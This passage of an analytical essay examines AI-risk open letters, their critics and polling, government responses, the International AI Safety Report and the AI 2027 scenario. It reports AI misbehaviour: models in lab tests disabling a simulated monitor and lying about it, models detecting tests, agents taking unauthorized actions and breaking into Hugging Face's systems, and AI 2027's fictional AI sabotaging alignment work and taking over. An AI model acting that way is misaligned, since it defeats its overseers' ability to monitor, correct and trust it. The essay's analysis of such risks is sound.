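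The wording that made the statement sound serious to experts put off some of the public. Someone who thinks AI should have a regulator but be a much lower priority than nuclear war will disagree with the statement, but might still support most of what its signers want. The 26 percent figure therefore probably overstates opposition to action on AI. Agreement with the statement may not reflect strong concern, either. In a poll of 2,444 adults in April 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 72 percent worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. When asked to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, 4 percent chose AI and 42 percent chose nuclear war.

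Rethink Priorities warns that people may not know their real reasons, and that the sample of objectors was small and unrepresentative. Younger objectors mentioned other priorities more often than older ones (43 percent versus 28 percent), but Rethink Priorities found this while exploring the data and wants it confirmed.

In Rethink Priorities' April poll, 51 percent of adults supported a pause on some AI research and 25 percent opposed it. YouGov had found 58 to 61 percent in support a little earlier. Rethink Priorities suspects its figure is lower because its question said only that "some" technology leaders had signed and also gave the opposing view. Hardly any of the interviewed signers, however, expected a pause to happen.

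### The critics

The pause letter's first footnote cites "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Four of the people who wrote that paper criticized the letter within days. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with the letter's call for watermarks and its line that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed both. They argued that phrases such as "powerful digital minds" lead people to trust what chatbots write and to blame the machine, rather than the company responsible for it, when something goes wrong. They said the letter ignored harms already under way, such as the exploitation of workers who filter disturbing material and the use of artists' work without consent, and they wanted the people affected to have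 a say. They also objected that the institute had listed eugenics among technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects that society had paused, when eugenics had already been catastrophic.

Margaret Mitchell, whose research was cited in the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4 (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). She also said the letter advanced a story about AI that benefits the institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute.

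The institute replied that it also cared about present harms and had supported rules on several of them, including the EU's AI Act. Researchers later ran experiments to test whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. In response to Mitchell's technical point, the institute suggested measuring power by the amount of computation used in training, a workable answer that should have been in the letter.

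Gebru and colleagues went too far in saying that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. It included questions about propaganda and lost jobs and a call for liability. Their charge of hype also looks much weaker now, given what AI agents can do. Their points about responsibility and representation were stronger. The institute boasted that the signers included 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors, who are poorly placed to speak for gig workers and illustrators.

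LeCun tweeted that he had not signed the letter because he disagreed with its premise, and later deleted the tweet. In a conversation with Andrew Ng, published as *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, he called the proposed pause "a new wave of obscurantism" and compared it to the Ottoman Empire's ban on the printing press. He said governments should regulate products but not research. He expected machines to match people in every domain within a few decades, but thought it was too early to make them safe because nobody yet had a design for one. He compared the attempt to designing seatbelts for a car that doesn't exist.

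Ng added that the biologists' pause of the 1970s, which the institute favored as an example, was a poor precedent because a government can order a company to switch off its servers but cannot recall an escaped virus. He thought a voluntary pause would never work among competing companies, and wrote on Twitter that a compulsory one would be "awful innovation policy" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

LeCun's distinction between research and products is sensible, but it helps his case less than he thought. Later in the same conversation he described OpenAI's work as product development and "not AI R&D", and said that stopping products was at least a legitimate question. The pause letter was about that kind of work at a few companies, and it left everyone else free to do research. The seatbelt argument is better, because in early 2023 nobody knew what a dangerous system would look like, and six months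 of writing rules for unknown machines might have achieved little. The usual answer is Russell's comparison with an asteroid, which is a reason to start early.

Signers mostly conceded that the pause was unlikely. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, Bengio replied to the charge of futility that people could say the same about efforts against climate change. He thought a society-wide discussion was worth starting even if the hope was slim. He also suspected that many people inside the companies wanted regulation, because without it the least careful company had the advantage. The institute told those who feared that other countries would catch up that six months was too short for that. If so, it was probably also too short to build the new regulators and auditors the letter called for, and the institute conceded in the FAQ that this would take longer.

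### What the companies did

No frontier company announced a pause in 2023. Musk launched xAI in July, less than four months after signing the letter. In late September, as the proposed six months ended, Amazon said it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Gizmodo (2023) called the so-called pause "more like a firing gun", but the money would very likely have come without the letter, since investors had already seen from ChatGPT what they might be missing.

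Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) concluded that the letter's organizers had failed to get a pause but had helped make it normal to voice deep fears about AI. The second claim is plausible and fits what the signers had hoped for, but it is one journalist's judgment. Millions of people were also trying chatbots for the first time that year, so nobody can say how much of the new unease the letter caused.

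Companies paused some training in 2026, though not because of any letter. OpenAI stopped part of its work for two weeks in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic held at the time that its safeguards prevented the kind of behavior that might require such a pause. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026) attributes this pause to two incidents that came to light in late July. In one, the model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a British government security test.

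These pauses were partial and fell well short of what the 2023 letter asked for, and neither company waited for an agreement that covered the others. Still, they count against Ng's view that asking labs to slow down is impractical, because two fierce competitors slowed down within weeks of each other once they had a reason they believed in. Meanwhile, Axios reported that all the frontier companies had joined in signing a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They had never all signed a call for a "pause", but "pacing" is a milder word that doesn't commit a company to any particular speed.

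### What governments did

Public officials have cited the texts. The institute says in its FAQ that UNESCO used the pause letter to press member states to work faster on its ethical principles for AI. In April 2023, a group of European legislators working on the AI Act cited the letter when they asked the presidents of the United States and the European Commission to call a world summit on AI. On September 13, 2023, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen read the one-sentence statement aloud in her annual speech to the European Parliament.

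Other links rest on timing or resemblance. In the week of the pause letter, the nonprofit Center for AI and Digital Policy asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases. The institute counts the complaint as part of the momentum, but a legal complaint usually takes more than a few days to write. Britain announced its AI safety summit on June 7, 2023, eight days after the one-sentence statement. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei two weeks before the announcement, and a private meeting with three chief executives may well have influenced him more than their signatures did. At the summit, 28 countries and the EU warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but cited neither the letter nor the statement.

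The record on laws is similar. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report their largest training runs to the government. This closely resembled the tracking that the pause letter had demanded, but officials had several other sources for the idea. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the letter. Legislators added duties for the most powerful general-purpose models during 2023. The letter was one of many influences on that change, and ChatGPT was surely a bigger one.

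By 2026 the US government was itself holding back some models. Fortune (2026) describes how export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and how officials delayed the full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It doesn't link these decisions to an open letter. In September 2026, eleven months after the statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, members of Congress introduced a bill to ban it. The bill is similar enough to the statement that some influence is likely, but the similarity doesn't prove it.

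### From researchers to unions and churches

Most of the prominent signers of the pause letter were researchers and technology executives. The one-sentence statement also drew experts on pandemics, climate and nuclear weapons, along with a US congressman and a former president of Estonia. The superintelligence statement of October 2025 drew a wider range of signers, including Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who had been Barack Obama's national security adviser. Evangelical leaders, an adviser to the pope on AI, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Prince Harry also signed. The Center for AI Safety called the signers the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

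All these people signed as individuals, but the declaration of March 2026 brought in organizations. The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and a technology institute belonging to the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions. It also lists both the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, and the Progressive Democrats of America. *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that the coalition wrote the text in several workshops before ratifying it.

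That process partly answers the critics of 2023. Unions of actors and teachers, whose work AI may replace, could help shape the text instead of being asked to sign a finished one. The content also changed. The declaration does not mention extinction, and only one of its five themes is about keeping humans in charge. Another covers childhood, family and faith. Gebru and colleagues had complained about language that makes software sound like a mind, and the declaration says AI must identify itself as artificial and must not claim experiences it lacks.

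Unions have their own reasons for joining. In April 2026 Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, appeared with Senator Bernie Sanders and other union leaders and called the race to advance AI "reckless and dangerous", according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026). They demanded that workers control how employers introduce AI. Someone who mainly fears losing a job to AI can sincerely support a ban on superintelligence without having a view on whether it would kill anyone. The pause letter's signers differed in much the same way, but the text calling for a ban openly includes reasons other than the danger to human life.

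The organizers also cite polls, sometimes carelessly. When they launched the superintelligence statement, Max Tegmark said that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The Future of Life Institute's poll had found that 5 percent supported the status quo of unregulated development, and the other 95 percent included everyone who was unsure or wanted some regulation. Tegmark overstated a result that was already strong, since 64 percent wanted to hold off on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute's *New Poll* (2026) surveyed 1,004 likely voters shortly before the declaration's release. Its most popular principle, with 83 percent agreeing, was that humanity must remain in control of AI. Almost nobody campaigns for the opposite, so the figure is little help in predicting which laws people would accept.

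Figures in Silicon Valley and the White House have attacked the institute's work as "doomerism" that would slow innovation and let China win, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). The institute is spending up to $8 million on advertisements in five states to reach voters directly. In March 2026, Florida Governor Ron DeSantis told state agencies to work with the institute on training crisis counselors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companions.

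This coalition will probably agree most easily on the declaration's call to protect children. "Shared Prosperity" will be harder, because progressive Democrats may read the principle that AI's benefits "should be shared broadly" as a case for taxing AI companies, while Glenn Beck, the conservative broadcaster who also endorsed the declaration, may well not read it that way.

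## The International AI Safety Report

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI, and Britain asked Yoshua Bengio to chair it. The report summarizes for governments what researchers know, what they don't know and where they disagree. Unlike an open letter, it doesn't recommend any policy.

### Who writes it and who has the last word

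The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) gives the rules for producing the report. Each country present at Bletchley nominates one person to an Expert Advisory Panel, as do the UN, the European Union and the OECD. The panel meets at least twice per edition and comments on drafts. Bengio chooses the writers, sets the scope and has the final say on the content, including the wording. If panel members can't agree, he decides, and those who still object can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

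Governments don't always nominate scientists to the panel. In July 2025 the American nominee was a lawyer at the Department of Commerce and the Mexican nominee was the managing director of a company, according to the list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. The writers, more than 30 of them for the 2026 edition, come mostly from universities and research institutes. Outside specialists read their early drafts. A later draft goes to the panel, to a group of senior advisers, and to reviewers from civil society and industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The writers don't have to accept anyone's comments. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, run the report's office, and Britain has agreed to keep providing an office until the report finds a permanent international home (UK government (2025)).

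This gives a lot of power to one man, who was also campaigning. The Future of Life Institute had consulted Bengio on its pause letter only months before Britain appointed him. His colleagues are the main check on him. Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton are senior advisers, but so is Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, and Narayanan's colleague Sayash Kapoor is one of the writers. Narayanan and Kapoor have long criticized exaggerated claims about AI, and they could easily complain in public if Bengio misused his position.

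### What the editions concluded

Seventy-five experts contributed to the interim edition of May 2024, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024). The systems it describes could converse on many topics and write short computer programs. Loss of control might become a risk as AI improved, and researchers disagreed about how likely it was. Developers had only limited safeguards and could rarely explain why a model had produced a particular answer.

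By the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), models had become markedly better at tests of programming and scientific reasoning, and companies were investing in agents, which are systems that pursue a goal with little supervision. The writers stopped work on December 5, 2024, but before they published in January, OpenAI announced results for a new model, o3. Bengio added a note at the front saying that o3 had made a breakthrough in abstract reasoning, on a test where he and many other experts had until recently thought such a result was out of reach. The results had implications for several risks, including loss of control, but nobody yet had evidence to confirm or rule out major new dangers.

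The team then published two short updates in the fall of 2025. The *First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered capabilities and their implications for risk, and the second covered safeguards. AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* reported that the number of companies with a framework for managing risks had more than doubled that year, but that it was uncertain how well the frameworks worked in practice.

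The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February. By then, AI had reached gold-medal level on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Agents could finish programming tasks that take a person half an hour about 80 percent of the time, up from tasks of under ten minutes a year earlier. Their performance was still uneven, and a pop-up advertisement could cause an entire task to fail.

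In this edition, loss of control means that AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This would require an AI system that has the necessary abilities, tends to use them harmfully, and is in a setting that gives it the chance. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks". But they described laboratory tests in which models disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about it. Models had also become better at telling tests from real use, so tests before release might miss dangerous abilities.

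Bengio and colleagues found that safeguards had improved but that none was reliable. In one project, volunteers and other outsiders contributed more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. The report therefore favors using several safeguards at once. If three filters each miss one harmful request in ten, and they fail independently, only one harmful request in a thousand gets past all three. But the second and third filters add nothing if the same trick fools all of them, so layering helps more when the filters have different weaknesses.

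### How the writers word a disagreement

Loss of control is one of the most contested subjects in the 2026 edition. The report says that some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, and cites six works for this view. It cites four works for the opposing view, that such catastrophes are implausible. Experts who hold that view think either that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. The report concludes that loss of control is "a risk with uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity".

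Both sides would probably recognize their own view here. The skeptics' two reasons are also useful, because a reader can watch for evidence against each. But a minister can't learn from this how many experts hold each view, or what "plausible" means. The median respondent to the 2023 AI Impacts survey, whose estimate was 5 percent, could fit in either group.

The conclusion is also slightly one-sided. Someone who thinks AI will never be capable enough considers the likelihood close to zero, not uncertain. Calling it uncertain means judging that the skeptics haven't proved their case. That judgment seems right, but the International AI Safety Report introduces it with "therefore", as if it followed from expert disagreement alone.

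In a looser example, the interim edition says that some experts thought a slowdown in AI progress "by far most likely", while others thought extremely rapid progress "possible or likely". One person could think both, since an outcome can be possible without being the most likely one.

### The comparison with climate science

When it announced the rules, the UK government said they drew on good practice at bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research for governments since the late 1980s. In practice, the report's process differs a good deal from the IPCC's.

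Government delegates must unanimously approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers, line by line. This takes long meetings and lets one delegation hold out for a weaker sentence, but governments find it hard to disown the text afterward. Governments don't approve the text of the International AI Safety Report, so they can't weaken it, but they can easily disown it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise for a separate UN panel, in which an advisory council could change the wording by a two-thirds vote on each amendment. This would remove the single-member veto, but it would also let a large enough bloc rewrite a scientific finding it disliked.

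IPCC reports also use fixed terms for probability. "Likely" means a chance of at least 66 percent and "very likely" at least 90 percent, and a separate scale shows how much confidence the evidence deserves. The International AI Safety Report mostly uses ordinary words, though it sometimes gives figures. For example, it cites a pilot study on whether AI could soon compress six years of progress into two. The median AI forecasting expert gave this a 20 percent chance and the median superforecaster 8 percent. Figures like these would have improved the passage on loss of control. Fixed terms might not have helped. Climate scientists can check their models against more than a century of temperature records, but nobody has a comparable record of AI systems escaping control.

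Bengio's team produced the interim edition of the International AI Safety Report in about six months and the two full editions about a year apart. By comparison, a full round of IPCC assessment takes five to seven years.

### The cost of slowness

Even a yearly report can lag behind this subject. The 2026 edition, released on February 3, 2026, used evidence published before December 2025 (AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026)). It reported that the best systems succeeded only half the time on programming tasks lasting just over two hours. In December, METR had estimated nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 at the same success rate, so the figure ministers received was less than half the current estimate when the report was published. Ten months later, the best models were often finishing a day's work.

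In February, the *International AI Safety Report* said that researchers had seen the abilities relevant to loss of control only in rudimentary forms, in specific laboratory settings. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A panel of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly had set up in 2025, with Bengio as co-chair, examined the incident. In the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio says that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

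People stopped the agents, so this was not a loss of control as the February edition defined it, and the UN panel does not predict a severe one. But a minister who had read in February that current systems lacked the capabilities would have had little reason to prepare for that summer. The panel released its brief on September 21 as an unedited advance version. A short paper on a single incident suits this field better than an annual volume, at least for urgent news, though it can't replace a full review of the evidence.

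### Who uses the report, and who withdrew

The report has become a regular part of the international AI summits. Bengio presented the interim edition in Seoul in 2024. The first full edition came out before the Paris summit in February 2025, and the second came out before India's summit a year later. A minister from the host country wrote a foreword to each edition. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) summarizes the latest edition.

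It is harder to show that the report has influenced laws. Bengio and colleagues note that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn company safety practices into legal requirements, but don't claim credit for this. Officials who write such laws also hear from companies, campaigners and their own advisers.

Of the thirty countries that had a nominee on the panel in January 2025, only the United States is missing from the list in the 2026 edition. A government can withhold its support without disputing any of the findings, though *Disappointed But Not Surprised*, in the newsletter equitablefutures, treats the absence as a rejection of the scientific consensus. The Trump administration opposes international bodies that create rules for AI, as Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) explains. This may well be why the United States is absent,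 though it would be an odd reason because the report proposes no rules.

The withdrawal had little effect on the text, since American academics still helped write it and American companies still reviewed it. The withdrawal matters more for what happens next, because most of the frontier companies are American and the US government has the most power over them.

### Criticisms and replies

One complaint is that the report concentrates on extreme risks. The 2026 edition dropped the 2025 edition's sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, though it still discusses fraud, fake sexual images, lost jobs and AI companions. Gebru and her coauthors had objected to the pause letter on much the same grounds. The report's writers reply that governments most need help where the science is least developed, and that the UN panel covers the broader effects. The panel's preliminary report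 does cover human rights, child safety and the economy, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), so the reply is a good one as long as ministers read both reports.

Others may find the report too cautious, and Bengio's own speeches give them some support. In February his team wrote that safeguards were improving but had significant limitations. On September 23 he told the UN Security Council that AI agents had done things "that would be crimes if committed by a human", and that the companies "offer no convincing technical solutions" (Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). The events of the summer explain part of the difference. The rest comes from writing as a group, and the edition warns that it doesn't necessarily represent the chair's views. Bengio states his own views publicly, but governments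 that read only the report get a milder account than he would give them. However, Narayanan and Kapoor also worked on the report, which should make it more persuasive to a minister who considers Bengio an alarmist.

The report deliberately gives no policy advice. Stephen Clare, one of its two lead writers, told China Daily that policymakers should prioritize understanding the situation better, wherever they stand on particular policies. Mila reports that the UN panel also makes no recommendations, for fear that its work would become politicized. Pielke's honest broker would show less restraint and at least lay out the options.

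The 2026 edition describes many safeguards but doesn't say how much evidence a minister should have before acting. It explains that governments which act too early may lock in measures that don't work, and that those which wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. The writers could help without recommending anything, for example by listing the test results that would justify holding back a model for each level of risk a government might accept. This would be difficult because, as they acknowledge, researchers can't yet say how capable a model must be before the risk of it undermining human control is high enough to justify mandatory safeguards.

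## AI 2027, a forecast written as a story

The International AI Safety Report describes what AI can do and what might go wrong, but readers still have to imagine how it would happen. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story of how it might, month by month from mid-2025, when AI agents are unreliable assistants, to December 2027, when AI becomes superhuman. Researchers in the 2023 survey didn't expect even human-level AI until about twenty years after that. In one of the story's two endings, AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

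### Why they wrote a story

Eli Lifland, one of the five authors, explained why they wrote the forecast as a story in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Many people had said that AI might take over, but he thought nobody had worked through what that would look like from start to finish. A concrete scenario lets critics point to the step they think is wrong. He also expected a wide audience to find a story more compelling than an abstract argument. The authors add on the project's website, *AI 2027*, that concrete predictions let people check years later who was right.

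The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked on governance at OpenAI and left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). In 2021 he had written a shorter scenario that correctly predicted sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. He founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* recounts. Lifland ranks first on RAND's forecasting leaderboard, Thomas Larsen had done AI safety research, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, forecast computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging, and Lifland attributes much of the project's success to the rewrite.

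The authors wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. For 2025 and 2026, they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. For the later months, they relied much more on judgment, informed by comments from more than 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems and react to each other's moves.

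AI 2027 has two endings. Its writers finished the "race" ending first and thought it more likely. They added a "slowdown" ending to show how people might stay in control, and because they worried that a single ending would make them look too certain. Lifland says they tried for a while to write a version in which people had more than two or three months to solve alignment, but couldn't make the geopolitics believable. In the published version, the developers end up with an aligned AI but can't confirm that it's aligned, so the happy ending depends partly on luck.

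### AI that speeds up AI research

A fictional American company called OpenBrain trains its AI mainly to do AI research. "AI 2027" expresses the resulting speedup as a multiplier, $m$. If $m$ is 3, OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in three weeks without AI.

| Date in the story | AI system | Multiplier | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Write code well under close management |
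| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Run experiments almost as well as top engineers |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Outdo the best human programmers |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 | Do most of the company's research |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Outdo every human AI researcher |

The multiplier rises slowly at first, even though the amount of labor grows very quickly. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which AI 2027 equates with 50,000 of the best programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Research still goes only four times as fast, because more programmers can't supply the computing power for experiments or decide which experiments are worth running. The multiplier rises further as OpenBrain trains its AI to choose and organize research.

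By the authors' estimate, better algorithms account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which grows at its usual rate throughout. Total progress therefore speeds up by roughly

$$\frac{m+1}{2}.$$

With a multiplier of 10 this comes to 5.5, and the authors say about 5.

AI 2027 dates the later milestones by estimating how long people alone would take to get from one to the next, then shortening that time to allow for AI's help. At a multiplier of 10, four years of work on algorithms takes about five months. This is how the story gets from AI that beats the best programmers in March 2027 to superhuman AI nine months later. It treats a pace up to five times slower or faster as plausible for this stretch, and at the slowest pace superhuman AI would arrive around the end of 2030.

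In the story, Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027, and by September OpenBrain's Chinese rival is only two months behind. That month, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their alignment work. Its training had rewarded answers that looked honest, but nobody could check whether they were honest except on a narrow range of tasks. A committee of officials and company leaders has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In the race ending, they keep using it, and it builds a successor that shares its goals. By 2030, AI controls nearly everything and no longer needs people. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain switches to a safer way of building AI.

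### The predictions so far

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated in February that AI was progressing at about 65 percent of the pace in the story. Counting every prediction equally would have given 75 percent, but seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so they averaged by category instead. By August the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 percent.

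The record on six of the predictions is mixed:

| Date | Prediction | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 74.5%, and 81% by the end of the year | Missed |
| June 2025 | Leading company worth $500 billion | OpenAI was worth this in October | About four months late |
| Late 2025 | Leading company earns $18 billion a year | OpenAI reached about $20 billion | Met |
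| Late 2025 | Rivals 3 to 9 months behind the leader | Top American companies 0 to 2 months apart | Missed |
| Early 2026 | AI makes work on algorithms 50% faster | Behind at first, ahead of the story by November | Probably late |
| Mid-2026 | China begins to merge its AI projects | No sign of it by August | Missed |

Other forecasters also overestimated the programming scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes a survey whose respondents expected 88 percent by the end of 2025 and underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

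The prediction about faster research matters most because the whole plot depends on it, and it is also the hardest to grade. AI 2027 started from too high an estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. METR then published a trial in which programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. The AI Futures Project (2026) suggests that the prediction's low grade is arguably unfair, since AI's help did grow a good deal during 2025, but the forecast was still wrong about the starting point.

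Outsiders have also compared the forecast with events. In the fall of 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* found events only about a month behind the story. That seems generous, since the best programming score at the end of the year was still below the forecast for mid-2025. The *AI 2027 Tracker*, which follows 53 predictions, found after about a year that risks were arriving before capabilities. Later events fit this pattern. In the story, OpenBrain learns only in January 2027 that its AI could hack into outside servers if it escaped, but OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026.

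### How the dates moved

When the authors published the story, they considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI. They also thought it could take many years longer, so the date by which they gave it an even chance of arriving was later than 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives their even-chance dates for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's date had moved to the end of 2030 and Lifland's to the start of 2035. Events were unfolding more slowly than in the story, the METR trial had been discouraging, and Lifland had corrected and then replaced the model behind his forecast.

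In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought both dates forward again, by about a year and a half, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than expected. A much larger change followed in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI alone had made total progress 1.7 times as fast, which put events five months ahead of the story. They now think that if nobody deliberately slows down, AI will probably be able to replace a company's human AI researchers in 2027. Their estimates of the chance that it can do all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35 to 65 percent.

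That is a big change to base mainly on one estimate about one company, and METR said it would not be surprised by an overall speedup anywhere from 1.3x to 3x. The estimate also exposed a problem with the authors' model. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speedup this large by November at less than 4 percent. The authors have some hypotheses about what went wrong but no firm conclusion.

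Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, first largely endorsed METR's findings, then objected that they are only about AI research. An AI that is superb at AI research might still need data from other fields before it could match their best experts, and collecting that data could take a long time. The objection seems right. METR's estimate is good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but it provides little evidence of how soon the gains would spread to medicine or engineering.

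Mowshowitz (2026) collected other reactions in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought AI could take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause, while many others remained skeptical.

### What the press reported, and who read it

In January 2026 The Guardian reported that a "leading AI expert" had delayed his timeline for the possible destruction of humanity. The AI Futures Project complained that this article and others implied that the authors had once been confident about 2027. Several newspapers also compared the year Kokotajlo had previously considered most likely with his new median estimate, which made his delay look about a year longer than it was. The authors concede that they hadn't displayed the right figures prominently. The title probably misled people too, since most will assume that a year in a forecast's title is the year it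 predicts. The coverage reversed in November, when Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, wrote in Defense One that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year".

In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read AI 2027, though that does not mean it changed any policy. Bengio recommends it on the project's website, with the caution that "nobody has a crystal ball".

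There is less evidence about the wider public. The authors predicted that AI would matter increasingly to voters, and chose a survey to track this. By August 2026 that survey had shown no increase, which the AI Futures Project calls its biggest predictive error. The authors think that AI has become much more prominent and that they may have picked a poor measure. The survey provides no evidence that their story made AI matter more to voters.

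### Criticisms and replies

A detailed story can seem more likely than it is. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this with professional forecasters in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations. Another group gave a higher chance to the Soviets invading Poland and relations then breaking off, although that is only one way relations could break off. Lifland gave perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance to the specific goals that AI develops in *AI 2027*, so the chance of the whole plot must be much lower.

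He replies that a vaguer account would be more likely to be true but less useful, and that any real future will contain unlikely details. Choosing the most likely event at every step would also make the story too uneventful. Suppose something drastic has a 3 percent chance of happening each month. It probably won't happen in any given month, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is about 52 percent.

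This justifies putting surprises in the story, but *AI 2027* should also have stated on its first page how likely its authors thought its pace was. The website calls the scenario "our best guess". Yet one author, replying to a skeptic's *My AI Predictions for 2027*, described it as roughly his 80th percentile for speed, which means he saw about a one in five chance of progress that fast.

Other critics objected to the model behind the dates. It relies on the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete, which METR found had been doubling about every four months since 2024. The authors thought the doublings might speed up, and even a small speedup has a large effect. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. The authors accepted several corrections from an outside critic and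 dropped one of their arguments for this kind of acceleration. They also admitted that a graph they had shared contained an error. In July 2025 they changed the model, which made its typical date a year and a half later. Lifland had never fully trusted the model, and his own date for AI that outdoes the best programmers had been more than a year later than the model's date.

Some skeptics pointed out that the story's assumptions would also help OpenAI raise money. Kokotajlo and his colleagues say they don't want to hype AI, and his departure from OpenAI makes that easier to believe.

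The last worry is that AI 2027 may encourage the race it describes. OpenBrain's leaders hesitate to stop because China is two months behind, and an official who reads this might conclude that America should get ready to race. Its authors reply that neither ending is a recommendation and that slowing down is the better of the two choices. Lifland and colleagues now call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The story also warns against racing, since nearly everyone dies in the ending where the race continues. But the warning will only persuade readers who believe that the AI would turn against its makers. Readers who doubt that can reject the ending and still conclude that America must race China, even though the Chinese mobilization is one of the predictions that had not come true by August 2026. The race among American companies has been closer than predicted,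 which makes it harder for any one of them to stop alone.

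## What employees of AI companies are free to say

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a document that would have bound him never to criticize the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). Because he refused, he can explain in public why he left. Other employees who worry about their company's models face similar pressures, most of them legal.

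### What keeps company researchers quiet

A confidentiality agreement bars an employee from sharing the company's secrets. These usually include unreleased models, test results and plans, which are most of what a worried researcher would want to talk about. A non-disparagement agreement also bars criticism, even when based only on public information.

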